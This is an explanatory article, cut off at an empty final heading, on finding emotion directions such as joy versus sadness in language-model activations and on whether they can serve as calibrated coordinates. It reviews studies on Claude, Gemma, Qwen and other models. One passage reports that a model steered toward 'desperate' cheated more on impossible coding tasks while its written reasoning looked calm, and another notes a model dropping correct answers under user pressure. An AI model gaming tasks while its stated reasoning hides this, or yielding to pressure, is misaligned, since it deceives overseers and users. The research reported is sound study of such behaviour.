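# Joy, Sadness and Other Emotion Directions in Transformer Activations: Can They Serve as Coordinates for What a Model Is Thinking?

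## What a concept direction is and what a coordinate requires

An emotion direction is a line through a language model's activation space along which texts about one emotion are separated from texts about another. To find one, a researcher runs a set of joyful texts and a set of sad texts through the model and records the activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each text. The researcher then averages the activations within each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a *concept direction* for joy versus sadness. Any other text's position along that direction is a single number, called the *reading*.

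A researcher could use two or three such directions as the axes of a plot, with joy against sadness on the horizontal axis, calm against agitation on the vertical axis, and a dot that moves as the model works through a sentence. The plot would be far easier to use than the raw numbers if it were accurate, but that depends on several conditions that subtracting two averages does not guarantee.

The directions concern how a model represents the concepts of joy and sadness, which plausibly help it predict text that people write. They do not settle whether the model feels anything.

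### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first gives each token a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer reads from the lists and adds its results back, so at any depth a token's list is the sum of its embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Parts of a layer called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, so the numbers at a full stop can carry a good deal of information about the sentence before it.

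An *activation* is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, each list has 5,120 entries, and researchers can record it at 41 depths. A reply of a hundred tokens produces 4,100 activations, or about 21 million numbers. No single entry has a reserved meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is why researchers look for directions, which combine many entries, rather than a single entry that represents joy.

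What a model is "thinking" can mean either its written reasoning or its internal state. The written reasoning is text that many models produce before they answer. The internal state is the set of activations behind each token, including the tokens of that reasoning. Here, "thought" means the internal state, which the written reasoning does not always reflect. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes programming tasks whose requirements the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not honestly meet. When researchers added a direction for "desperate" to the activations, the model cheated more often, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone who read only the reasoning in those cases would have missed the change, which is the main reason for reading the activations directly.

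### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meaning has directions is older than neural language models. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. Three dimensions, which he called evaluation, potency and activity, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Osgood found his axes in people's answers to explicit questions, while later work looks for axes in a model's internal values, which nobody designed to measure meaning.

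The first well-known example of a concept direction came from word embeddings. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The pattern was real but inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on a test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger test.

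In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a design that predates the transformer, to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier using all the units reached 92.88%. When they held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated reviews with that sentiment, though the negative ones sometimes contained cheerful sentences. They also printed reviews with the text coloured green or red by the unit's value, an early version of the displays that people now build for emotions.

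Transformers seldom represent a concept with a single unit. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction instead, in the small models GPT-2 and Pythia. They filled in a template about a film with positive adjectives ("incredible") or negative ones ("horrible"), took the activations at the adjective and tried five ways of finding a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest was to subtract one group's mean from the other's. In the first layer of GPT-2's smallest version, the five directions nearly agreed. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, against 0.02 or less for a random direction. When the tokens of a text were coloured by their projection onto such a direction, the results looked sensible even for the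 opening of *Harry Potter* in French. Tigges and colleagues described these plots as qualitative and no substitute for statistical tests.

For stronger evidence, they took film reviews that Pythia classified correctly and removed the sentiment component from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent. Removing the sentiment component only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, even though commas have no sentiment of their own. The direction in this test was tuned to change the model's output, and a direction computed from averages may have a weaker effect. In a related test, which swapped the sentiment component between reviews, the tuned direction flipped 53.5% of the model's classifications and the difference of means only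 17.4%.

Results like these are usually cited to support the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They separate a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because language models arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle, which no single line can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception.

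A claim that a feature is linear should name the model, the layer, the feature and the texts used to test it. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but on the same boards it distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. "Joy" is also a label that people chose, so a clean joy direction in one model on one set of stories is weak evidence about other models or other stories.

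### Valence, arousal and Russell's circle

The usual names for the axes of an emotion map come from psychology. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and *arousal* is how activated it is, from sleepy to alert. James Russell's circumplex model of 1980 arranges emotions around a circle on these two dimensions. Excitement and contentment are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and contentment is low. Russell placed 28 states on the circle, according to *Effects of affective priming through music on the use of emotion words*. *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting* describes the centre of the plane as a neutral state, so the map has a meaningful origin.

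The axes are partly a matter of choice, so two people can agree on where emotions lie and still disagree about what an axis measures. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes how a later model rotated the axes by 45 degrees. One new axis, "positive affect", ran from excited to sluggish, and the other, "negative affect", ran from distressed to relaxed. Both models describe the same circle, but a reader who takes "positive affect" to mean happiness will misread positions on it. *Ousiometrics* proposes power, danger and structure as better axes for meaning in general, though it largely agrees with Russell about where emotions lie.

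Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that the 171 emotion vectors they extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary mainly along axes close to valence and arousal, the axes of Russell's plane. This resemblance makes it reasonable to borrow the names, but it does not establish a neutral centre or a rating scale like those of the human map.

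### A direction in three numbers

Suppose a model's activations had three entries instead of thousands, and averaged (2, 1, 0) on joyful texts and (0, 1, 2) on sad ones. Subtracting the sad average from the joyful one gives (2, 0, −2), and dividing that by its length, about 2.83, gives the direction (0.71, 0, −0.71), which has length one. The midpoint between the two averages is (1, 1, 1). We can then score a text by subtracting the midpoint from its activation, multiplying the result by the direction entry by entry, and adding up the products.

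| | Activation | Minus the midpoint | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy mean | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | +1.41 |
| Sadness mean | (0, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) | −1.41 |
| Text A | (1.5, 4, 0.5) | (0.5, 3, −0.5) | +0.71 |
| Text B | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | +0.71 |

Text A and Text B get the same reading, halfway from the midpoint to the joy mean. That is a fair description of Text B, which lies exactly on the line between the two averages. Text A lies far off the line because its second entry is 4, while both averages have 1. The direction has a zero in that place, so this difference doesn't affect the reading. Only about 5% of Text A's squared distance from the midpoint lies along the joy–sadness line. The other 95% might reflect anger, formality or the subject of gardening, and the reading can't be used to determine which.

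The same thing happens in real models, though less starkly. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, and used GPT-4o to write each with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles, including formal, casual and child-friendly. This gave 3,536 texts in matched pairs. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between good and bad pointed almost the same way in new events as in the events used to define the sentiment direction, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But within an individual pair, that direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared difference between the two versions.

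The two findings are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Du and colleagues could recover the tone and the intended audience from the remainder better than with shuffled labels. In Llama, they also used it to change the tone of the output, while the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of cases. A reading on the shared direction is therefore a poor summary of any one text, although it reasonably summarizes what good outcomes have in common.

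### What a reading can claim

People who report a concept direction may be claiming any of several things, and the evidence for one is often presented as though it covered the rest. In rough order of how much they ask for:

1. Separation: the direction tells apart the texts with the two labels.
2. Ordering: among new texts, a higher reading goes with more joy.
3. Amount: the readings lie on a fixed scale, with a known zero, where equal steps stand for equal differences in joy.
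4. Constancy: the same reading means the same thing in a poem, a bug report and a conversation in French.
5. Use: the model's own computation depends on the direction.

A classifier only needs to separate its inputs or, at most, order them. Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit sorted reviews with one threshold, and it would have sorted them equally well if someone had multiplied all its values by ten, added five and moved the threshold to match. A coordinate also needs a unit, so that we can say a model's state moved twice as far toward joy in one conversation as in another. It needs an origin, so that we can say the state is joyful and not merely less sad than some other state. Its axis must also mean the same thing in both conversations for us to put them on the same plot.

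The origin is the easiest to overlook, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels it. Suppose the first entry of every activation in the example were larger by 3. The joy mean becomes (5, 1, 0) and the sadness mean (3, 1, 2), but their difference, and so the direction, is unchanged. Multiplying the activations by the direction without first subtracting the midpoint now gives +3.54 for joy and +0.71 for sadness, which wrongly suggests that sad text is mildly joyful. Subtracting the new midpoint restores +1.41 and −1.41. Zero still marks only the point halfway between two chosen sets of texts. Neutral text may not fall there, whereas the centre of Russell's circle is neutral by definition.

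The unit is also a choice. Many tools report the cosine between activation and direction, which divides the projection by the length of the activation. Text A and Text B, which tied at +0.71, have cosines of 0.16 and 0.38, because Text A's large second entry makes its activation longer. Neither measure is wrong, but they rank the two texts differently. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) frames the general issue in terms of which changes in the description of the space leave a quantity unchanged. The difference between two means is still the difference between those means after any shift of the origin or stretching of the space. Cosines keep their values under rotation and uniform rescaling, but not under uneven stretching. Distances and lengths also require a fixed scale. A study can therefore establish a direction under very weak assumptions,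 then report angles or magnitudes that depend on stronger assumptions it never stated or tested.

Even for sentiment, there is little evidence that position along a direction measures amount. Tigges and colleagues sampled words from across the range of their sentiment direction in ordinary web text and had GPT-4 label them. The extremes were mostly positive or negative, as expected, but the wide middle was mostly neutral words and did not shade gradually from one pole to the other. This is good support for separation at the ends, but gives little reason to think that a step from 0.2 to 0.4 means the same as a step from 0.8 to 1.0. They also asked whether the line from negative to positive represents one feature or two, since the same activations fit a description with one axis for sentiment and another for how emotionally charged a word is. A joy–sadness axis alone might not distinguish a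 bittersweet text from a tax form, because both could score zero.

Use is somewhat separate from the other four claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which a classifier on the activations can demonstrate, and using it, which only an intervention such as deletion can demonstrate. A feature may be readable from the activations without the model relying on it. Use also doesn't establish a scale, which matters just as much for a map. Pythia depended heavily on its sentiment direction, but that dependence did not give the direction a unit or a neutral point.

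### The AI Mood Ring

The AI Mood Ring, a public demonstration that runs on Qwen3-14B, has a display that suggests more than its evidence supports. It uses seven vectors, for joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger. Each vector starts as the difference between two average activations over response tokens, one from 100 responses under system prompts that called for the emotion and the other from 100 responses under prompts that called for the opposite. Whatever the vector shares with the other six is then removed. As the model writes, the tool computes the cosine between the current activation and each vector and colours the token for the highest-scoring emotion.

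The makers also counted the tokens of each colour for several kinds of prompt. Poetry produced far more sad tokens than the other kinds and the largest share of love tokens, while code and mathematics gave similar results. Requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful prompts, raised both fear and joy. The poetry result is believable, and it requires little more than separation, meaning that the vectors' average readings over many tokens differ between kinds of writing.

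Colouring a single token requires much more. To call a word sad and not afraid, the tool must compare readings on different directions, and those readings are comparable only if they share a zero and a unit. The tool takes each emotion's reading from the layer where its stripped-down vector is longest, so two competing scores may come from different layers. If the model's typical activation leans slightly toward the joy vector, this raises the joy score on every token, whatever the text is about. The tool also assigns an emotion to every token, even a closing bracket in a line of code, because one of the seven scores is always the largest.

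## Extracting emotion directions and the geometry they show

The AI Mood Ring builds each vector from one emotion and its opposite. The most detailed studies of emotion directions instead contrast each emotion with the average of many others, using stories rather than system prompts. Researchers can then compare the resulting directions with one another and with human ratings of the same emotions. The map these directions form looks similar in many models, but researchers can recover much of it from the words in the stories alone.

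### From stories to an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues described the method that several later studies follow. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. They used 171 emotion words and 100 topics, with 12 stories for each combination, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 overall. The stories for every emotion cover the same topics, so the subject matter largely cancels when the researchers subtract one average from another. They turned the stories into vectors in four steps.

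1. Run each story through the model and record the activation h at every token, at one layer. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Average the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For a story of T tokens:

   a = [h(50) + h(51) + … + h(T)] ÷ (T − 49)

2. Average a over all the stories for one emotion. The results are the emotion means: μ(joy), μ(sadness) and so on.

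3. Subtract. A two-pole contrast takes one emotion's mean from another's:

   d = μ(joy) − μ(sadness)

   A one-against-the-rest contrast subtracts m, the mean over all the emotions:

   v(joy) = μ(joy) − m, where m = [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(171)] ÷ 171

4. Run emotionally neutral text through the model and find the principal components of its activations. These are the axes u(1), u(2) and so on, each of length one, along which the activations vary most. Take enough of them to cover half the variance, and subtract the part of v that lies along each:

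   v′ = v − [v·u(1)] u(1) − … − [v·u(k)] u(k)

The reason for the last step is that a direction that varies a lot in unemotional text probably tracks something other than emotion, such as formatting or how common the words are. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the step reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in readings, and that their qualitative findings held without it.

The two contrasts in step 3 are closely related, because subtracting v(sadness) from v(joy) cancels m and leaves μ(joy) − μ(sadness). A set of emotion vectors is therefore enough to compute a joy–sadness axis, unless the study has rescaled each vector to length one, as some do.

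A single emotion vector, however, depends on which other emotions are on the list. Suppose again that joyful texts average (2, 1, 0) and sad texts (0, 1, 2). If the list holds only these two emotions, their vectors are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are exact opposites. If we add anger, with a mean of (0, 4, 1), the vectors for joy and sadness become (1.33, −1, −1) and (−0.67, −1, 1), and their cosine rises from −1 to −0.29, even though the joyful and sad texts are unchanged. The difference between the two vectors is still (2, 0, −2). If neutral text varies mainly in the second entry, Step 4 would set that entry to zero in both vectors, and the cosine would drop to −0.94.

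Subtracting the list's mean from each vector makes the vectors add up to zero, so some cosines must be negative. Among six vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −0.2. Among 171, it is −0.006, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain a clearly negative cosine on a list that long.

### The map in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Among the 171 emotion vectors, those for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. Fear lies close to anxiety, joy to excitement, and sadness to grief. Sofroniew and colleagues also grouped the vectors into ten clusters. One contained joy, excitement and elation; another contained sadness, grief and melancholy; and a third contained anger, hostility and frustration.

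They then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors to find the axes along which the emotions differ most. The first component, PC1, accounted for about 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second, PC2, accounted for about 15%, with enthusiastic and outraged toward one end and nostalgic and fulfilled toward the other. They could compare these positions with human ratings for 45 of the emotions, using a 1977 study by Russell and Albert Mehrabian. PC1 correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81, and PC2 with rated arousal at 0.66.

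These are high correlations for axes that the researchers found without using any ratings. Squaring them shows that PC1 accounts for about 66% of the variation in the pleasure ratings and PC2 for about 44% of the variation in the arousal ratings. Together the two components account for roughly 41% of the variation among the emotion vectors, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out more than half of it.

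PC1 is also not a joy–sadness axis, since fear and panic sit at its negative end. On Russell's circle, sadness is both less pleasant and less activated than joy, so the line between them is diagonal. A text's score on that line could rise because the text became more pleasant or because it became livelier, so a researcher who wants to measure valence alone needs a different direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the map surprising and treated it as a sanity check on their vectors. They expected that a simple embeddings model, which only turns text into vectors, might show similar structure if applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words alone. Others have since tested this directly.

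### The same recipe in Gemma 2

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the recipe to Google's open model Gemma 2 27B. He used the base version, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. None of the 300 used the emotion's name.

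At layer 31 of 46, PC1 accounted for 26.7% of the variation and correlated with rated pleasure at 0.72. Resampling the 45 rated emotions gave a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.85, so 45 words are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The interval includes Claude's 0.81, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance. PC2 correlated with arousal at 0.67, but Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated because the result depended on the choice of layer and on using the full list of emotions.

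The closest neighbors were unsurprising, with a cosine of 0.977 between the vectors for "joyful" and "happy" and 0.987 between those for "afraid" and "scared". The ten clusters were less stable. When Hollowell repeated the clustering from 50 random starting points, the average agreement between runs was 0.69, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement. Words such as "infatuated" and "bored" moved between clusters, so any coloring of emotions by family is partly arbitrary for borderline words.

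Hollowell also checked whether the geometry holds for text other than the stories. He took 723 documents that had strongly activated the vectors, about 832,000 tokens, and correlated the readings of every pair of vectors across those tokens. Pairs with more similar directions also had more strongly correlated readings, and the correlation between these two measures was 0.91. Part of this agreement is mathematical, because two vectors that point nearly the same way give similar readings on almost any text, whatever they represent.

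### How much of the map is word meaning

A token's embedding, which the model looks up in a fixed table, is the same in every context. For his baseline, Hollowell averaged the embeddings of each story's tokens from the 50th token onward, then applied the same subtraction and neutral-component removal, without running any layer of the model. This average ignores word order, so it cannot represent who in a story is afraid, or whether a "not" applies to "afraid" or to something else.

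| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 27B, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation on PC1 | about 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variation on PC2 | about 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| PC1 and rated pleasure | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| PC2 and rated arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Hollowell then compared the cosine for each pair of emotions in the embeddings with the same pair's cosine at layer 31. The two sets agreed at 0.88, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The first twelve layers averaged 0.89 on the same comparison, so by this measure they added almost nothing. In the embeddings, "joyful" and "happy" already had a cosine of 0.92.

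The stories seem to avoid naming their emotion, so this structure must come from their other words. Stories about grief presumably mention funerals and tears more often than stories about amusement. Such differences show up in an average over 1,200 stories even if the model does not represent what happens in them.

Between the embeddings and layer 31, the share of variation in the pleasure ratings that PC1 accounts for rises from 23% to 52%, and the share in the arousal ratings that PC2 accounts for rises from 3% to 45%. So at least in this model, the expectation that simple embeddings would show similar structure largely held for which emotions resemble each other, about half held for valence, and did not hold for arousal.

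A sensible map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out how a character feels, because averaging the words would produce much of the same map. The directions at layer 31 may still reflect more than word averages, since a model could use context heavily and arrange the emotions in the same way. Distinguishing these possibilities requires texts whose emotion changes while their words stay nearly the same, which a comparison of overall geometry doesn't include.

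### Other sizes, training and model families

In his second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell ran the same stories through Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests). PC1 correlated with rated pleasure at 0.71 to 0.78 in all six models. PC2 correlated with arousal less consistently, at 0.36 to 0.67. In the nine pairs of models he compared, the patterns of cosines among the 171 emotions agreed at more than 0.99.

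The correspondence was close enough to predict one model's vectors from another's. Hollowell took four-fifths of the emotions and found the rotation and rescaling that best mapped their vectors from one model to the other. He then applied the same transformation to the remaining emotions and checked whether each mapped vector was closest to its counterpart among all 171. Across fifteen pairs of models, only one emotion in one pair failed this test.

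This is limited evidence of a common emotional structure, because words alone do nearly as well. Every model had read the same stories, so Hollowell repeated the test using half of the topics for the source model and the other half for the target, and the maps still worked. But a baseline that used only the words in the stories, with no fitted map, also matched about 88% of the emotions across the two halves. With the full set of stories, maps between the models' embedding tables matched every held-out emotion in every pair of models. Hollowell concludes that the geometry is "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus", that is, from word meanings and the stories themselves.

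In larger models, the emotions vary along more directions, so valence alone captures less of the difference between them. In the base models, the share of the variation along PC1, the valence axis, fell from 31.6% at 2 billion parameters to 26.7% at 27 billion, while its correlation with human ratings of pleasure hardly changed.

Instruction tuning made little difference to the overall map. It raised the valence correlation by an average of 0.06 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.08. Both changes were smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had decided in advance to count. "Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the emotions that moved most at every model size.

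All six of these models come from one family and share a tokenizer, so their agreement may not extend to other models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares twelve models from six families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 21 categories, including neutral, and short third-person passages that describe each emotion. The method is simpler than that of Sofroniew and colleagues. It records activations only at the final token of each passage and does not remove neutral components. For each model, it uses the layer where the emotions are furthest apart.

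Among instruction-tuned models from five of the families, the geometries had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, meaning that the models largely agreed on which pairs of emotions are more alike. Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its base version correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. In that base model, even unrelated neutral sentences had activations with an average cosine of 0.997, so nearly all activations pointed the same way and the cosines carried little information. Jeong used the same procedure for all twelve models. In two of them, he also tried reading activations while the model was writing, and found that changing this method's settings could leave almost no agreement between geometries from the same model.

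Jeong compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose emotion geometries correlated at 0.81. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in 80% of scenarios, while Llama did so in 20%. The comparison covers only one pair of models and ten scenarios, but it suggests that two models can arrange emotions similarly and still respond very differently to the same pressure.

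The valence result does not depend on stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used stories generated by two other models and found correlations between PC1 and valence of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the highest values across all layers, so they are somewhat higher than would be expected from a layer chosen in advance.

### Other languages and human-written text

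Most of this evidence comes from model-written English fiction. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether directions found in synthetic text also hold for human-written text. They started with neutral sentences and synthetic rewrites expressing various emotions, and found the main axes of variation in the activations. They then ran existing collections of human-written text through the models, including Reddit comments, news headlines, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, and texts in Spanish, Italian and French.

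The average cosine between an emotion's centre in the human-written text and its centre in the synthetic text was 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse an axis. The distances between emotions transferred less reliably. OLMo-2 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had an average cosine of 0.90, yet Reichman and colleagues describe its emotion spaces for the different collections as "mutually unintelligible". In Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version had the higher cosine, 0.93 against 0.84, but its distances were badly distorted on more of the collections. Two texts might therefore lie in roughly the right directions from the centre of the map even when the distance between them is meaningless.

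The axes also differed slightly from those in Claude and Gemma. PC1 again resembled valence, but PC2 looked more like dominance, meaning how much control a person has, and PC4 was the closest match to arousal. A tool that assumes the second axis is arousal would have mislabelled it here.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared English with Chinese by a different method, sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break activations down into many directions, called features. For 26 emotions in each language, they gathered the features that related words activated in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In Gemma, this gave 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. When they compressed these features into three dimensions, the layout in each language followed human ratings of valence and arousal. The features common to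 both languages also predicted people's ratings of words.

That result is evidence of considerable overlap between the two languages. But the compression used the emotion labels, so the match between its layout and the ratings is less surprising than it would be with principal components. The inputs were also single words, so the finding is mostly about word meaning.

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 between vectors from five languages in Qwen3-8B, and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. These vectors represent the task of classifying emotions, not individual emotions such as joy or sadness. The high cosines suggest that each model carries out this task in a similar way across languages such as German and Chinese.

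### From text to images

Images are a harder test because a photograph of a face shares no vocabulary with a story. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept both text and images: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three sets of stories, two sets of real faces, and synthetic portraits and scenes. For images, they averaged activations over all the positions that represent the picture. They also removed neutral components and rescaled each vector to length one.

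Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. Moving an activation one unit along the text vector raises its projection onto the image vector by the same fraction of a unit.

The arrangement of the six emotions was more similar between text and images than the individual directions were. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned five of the text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For one set of real faces and both kinds of synthetic image, the cosine between the rotated sixth vector and its image counterpart was 0.29 to 0.53, which was higher than with shuffled emotion labels in all 27 comparisons. For the other set of real faces, RAF-DB, the cosine was only 0.08 to 0.21, and it was higher than with shuffled labels in four of nine comparisons. In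 the RAF-DB vectors, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger than in the other sources.

The same approach worked between models. The entries of an activation in Ministral have no fixed relation to those in Qwen, so vectors for the same emotion initially had cosines near zero. Xing and colleagues fitted a map between the two models using photographs from ImageNet, a general collection of labelled images, without using the six emotion vectors. After this translation, the matching vectors had cosines of 0.40 to 0.55. Because the map was fitted on general images while the emotion vectors came from faces, this is some of the best evidence that the correspondence involves more than shared words. An axis from one model still has to be translated before it can be used in another, and the translation introduces its own error.

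### Why matching maps do not validate an axis

Most of these comparisons test whether two sets of emotions have the same shape, and by design ignore how that shape is rotated. For example, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the layout of 17 emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B with human ratings of valence and arousal, after rotating and rescaling each layout to fit the ratings as closely as possible. This is a reasonable way to compare shapes, but a good match after rotation does not show that a layout's original horizontal axis measured valence.

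The comparisons also use averages, while a moving dot on a plot uses single activations. In the three-number example, the means for joy and sadness are 2.83 apart. Suppose readings on individual texts form a bell curve around each mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A random joyful text would then score above a random sad one more than 99.9% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, it would do so only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The means, the directions and the cosines between directions would be the same in both cases. With 1,200 stories per emotion, researchers can estimate the means accurately even when single readings are this noisy.

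Hollowell's data show that two models can have nearly the same emotion geometry but give different emotion readings. He used the emotion vectors of each instruction-tuned Gemma model to read both that model and its base version on 500 neutral dialogues. He first subtracted each model's average activation, since a large shared average can make any two sets of readings look alike. He then averaged each emotion's readings over the dialogues and compared the two models across the 171 emotions. The correlation was 0.83 for the 2-billion-parameter pair and 0.95 for the 27-billion pair, but −0.12 for the 9-billion pair, even though the two 9-billion models have almost identical emotion geometries. A few entries with very large variation caused the disagreement, and they could not be detected from the geometry.

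Adding more models does not solve the problem if they all read the same texts. If the joyful stories happened to have shorter sentences than the sad ones, the joy–sadness direction in every model that represents sentence length would partly measure that difference. The models would agree with one another at least as well as before, and a terse bug report would score as slightly joyful in all of them.

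## Turning directions into coordinates

Using emotion directions as coordinates also requires a zero point, a unit and a way to handle directions that partly measure the same thing. Researchers make these choices differently, so two studies can start from the same joy direction and give the same text different coordinates.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

A coordinate on one axis has the form

c = (h·d − z) ÷ u

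Here h is the activation, d is a direction of length one, z is the reading that counts as zero, and u is the size of one unit. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) sets z to the mean and u to the standard deviation of readings over a training collection of images. If someone did the same for joy with a collection of texts, a coordinate of 2 would mean a text's reading is two standard deviations above the collection's mean. The same text would have a higher coordinate against a collection of obituaries than against one of birthday cards.

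Emotion studies use other zero points. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, measure from the average of neutral comments in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) treats the average of six emotional versions of each scenario as neutral. It supports this choice with a 91% success rate at steering the model's output toward the intended emotion. This is weak evidence, because adding a direction can produce the right emotion even if the average it was measured from was not neutral.

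The average of a list of emotions is neutral only if the list is balanced. In Hollowell's analysis of Gemma 2 27B, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the negative half of the valence axis. He attributed the imbalance to the word list because human ratings of the words predicted at least as many on the negative side. Zero on that axis is therefore the centre of that particular list of words.

Comparing emotions also requires a separate zero point for each direction. Hollowell gave the model 12 emotional scenarios and measured all 171 vectors on each one. The expected emotion never had the highest raw reading, because the vectors had large and differing baselines. After he subtracted each vector's average across the scenarios, the expected emotion was among the top 15 in all 12 cases. He treats this result as tentative evidence, because he chose the correction after the first test had failed and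 a place in the top 15 is easier to reach than first place. Differing baselines could also distort the AI Mood Ring's readings.

Comparing readings across emotions also requires a choice of unit. Hollowell measured how far each vector's average reading on stories about its emotion exceeded its average on ordinary text, in standard deviations of the ordinary-text readings. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations, but the gap was 3.86 for "playful" and less than 1.2 for "upset". A reading two standard deviations above the ordinary-text average is therefore higher than the average for upset stories but only about halfway to the average for playful ones. A researcher could instead use each emotion's gap as its unit, so that the average story for that emotion scores 1. Standard deviations measure how unusual a reading is for ordinary text, while the gap unit measures how close it comes to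 the average story for that emotion. To show that equal steps mean equal differences in joy, the researcher would still need texts that people had rated for joyfulness.

Readings also depend on the lengths of the emotion vectors and the activations. The lengths of the 171 emotion vectors correlated at 0.41 with their positions on the valence axis. "Troubled" and "bitter" were among the shortest, and "playful", "kind" and "hysterical" were among the longest. Unless a tool rescales the vectors to length one, "playful" gets a larger reading than "bitter" from an activation that is equally well aligned with both. The average length of the activations grew from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last, so a raw reading of 100 would be about 11% of the average length at the first layer and about 0.2% at the last.

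### Correcting for overlapping axes

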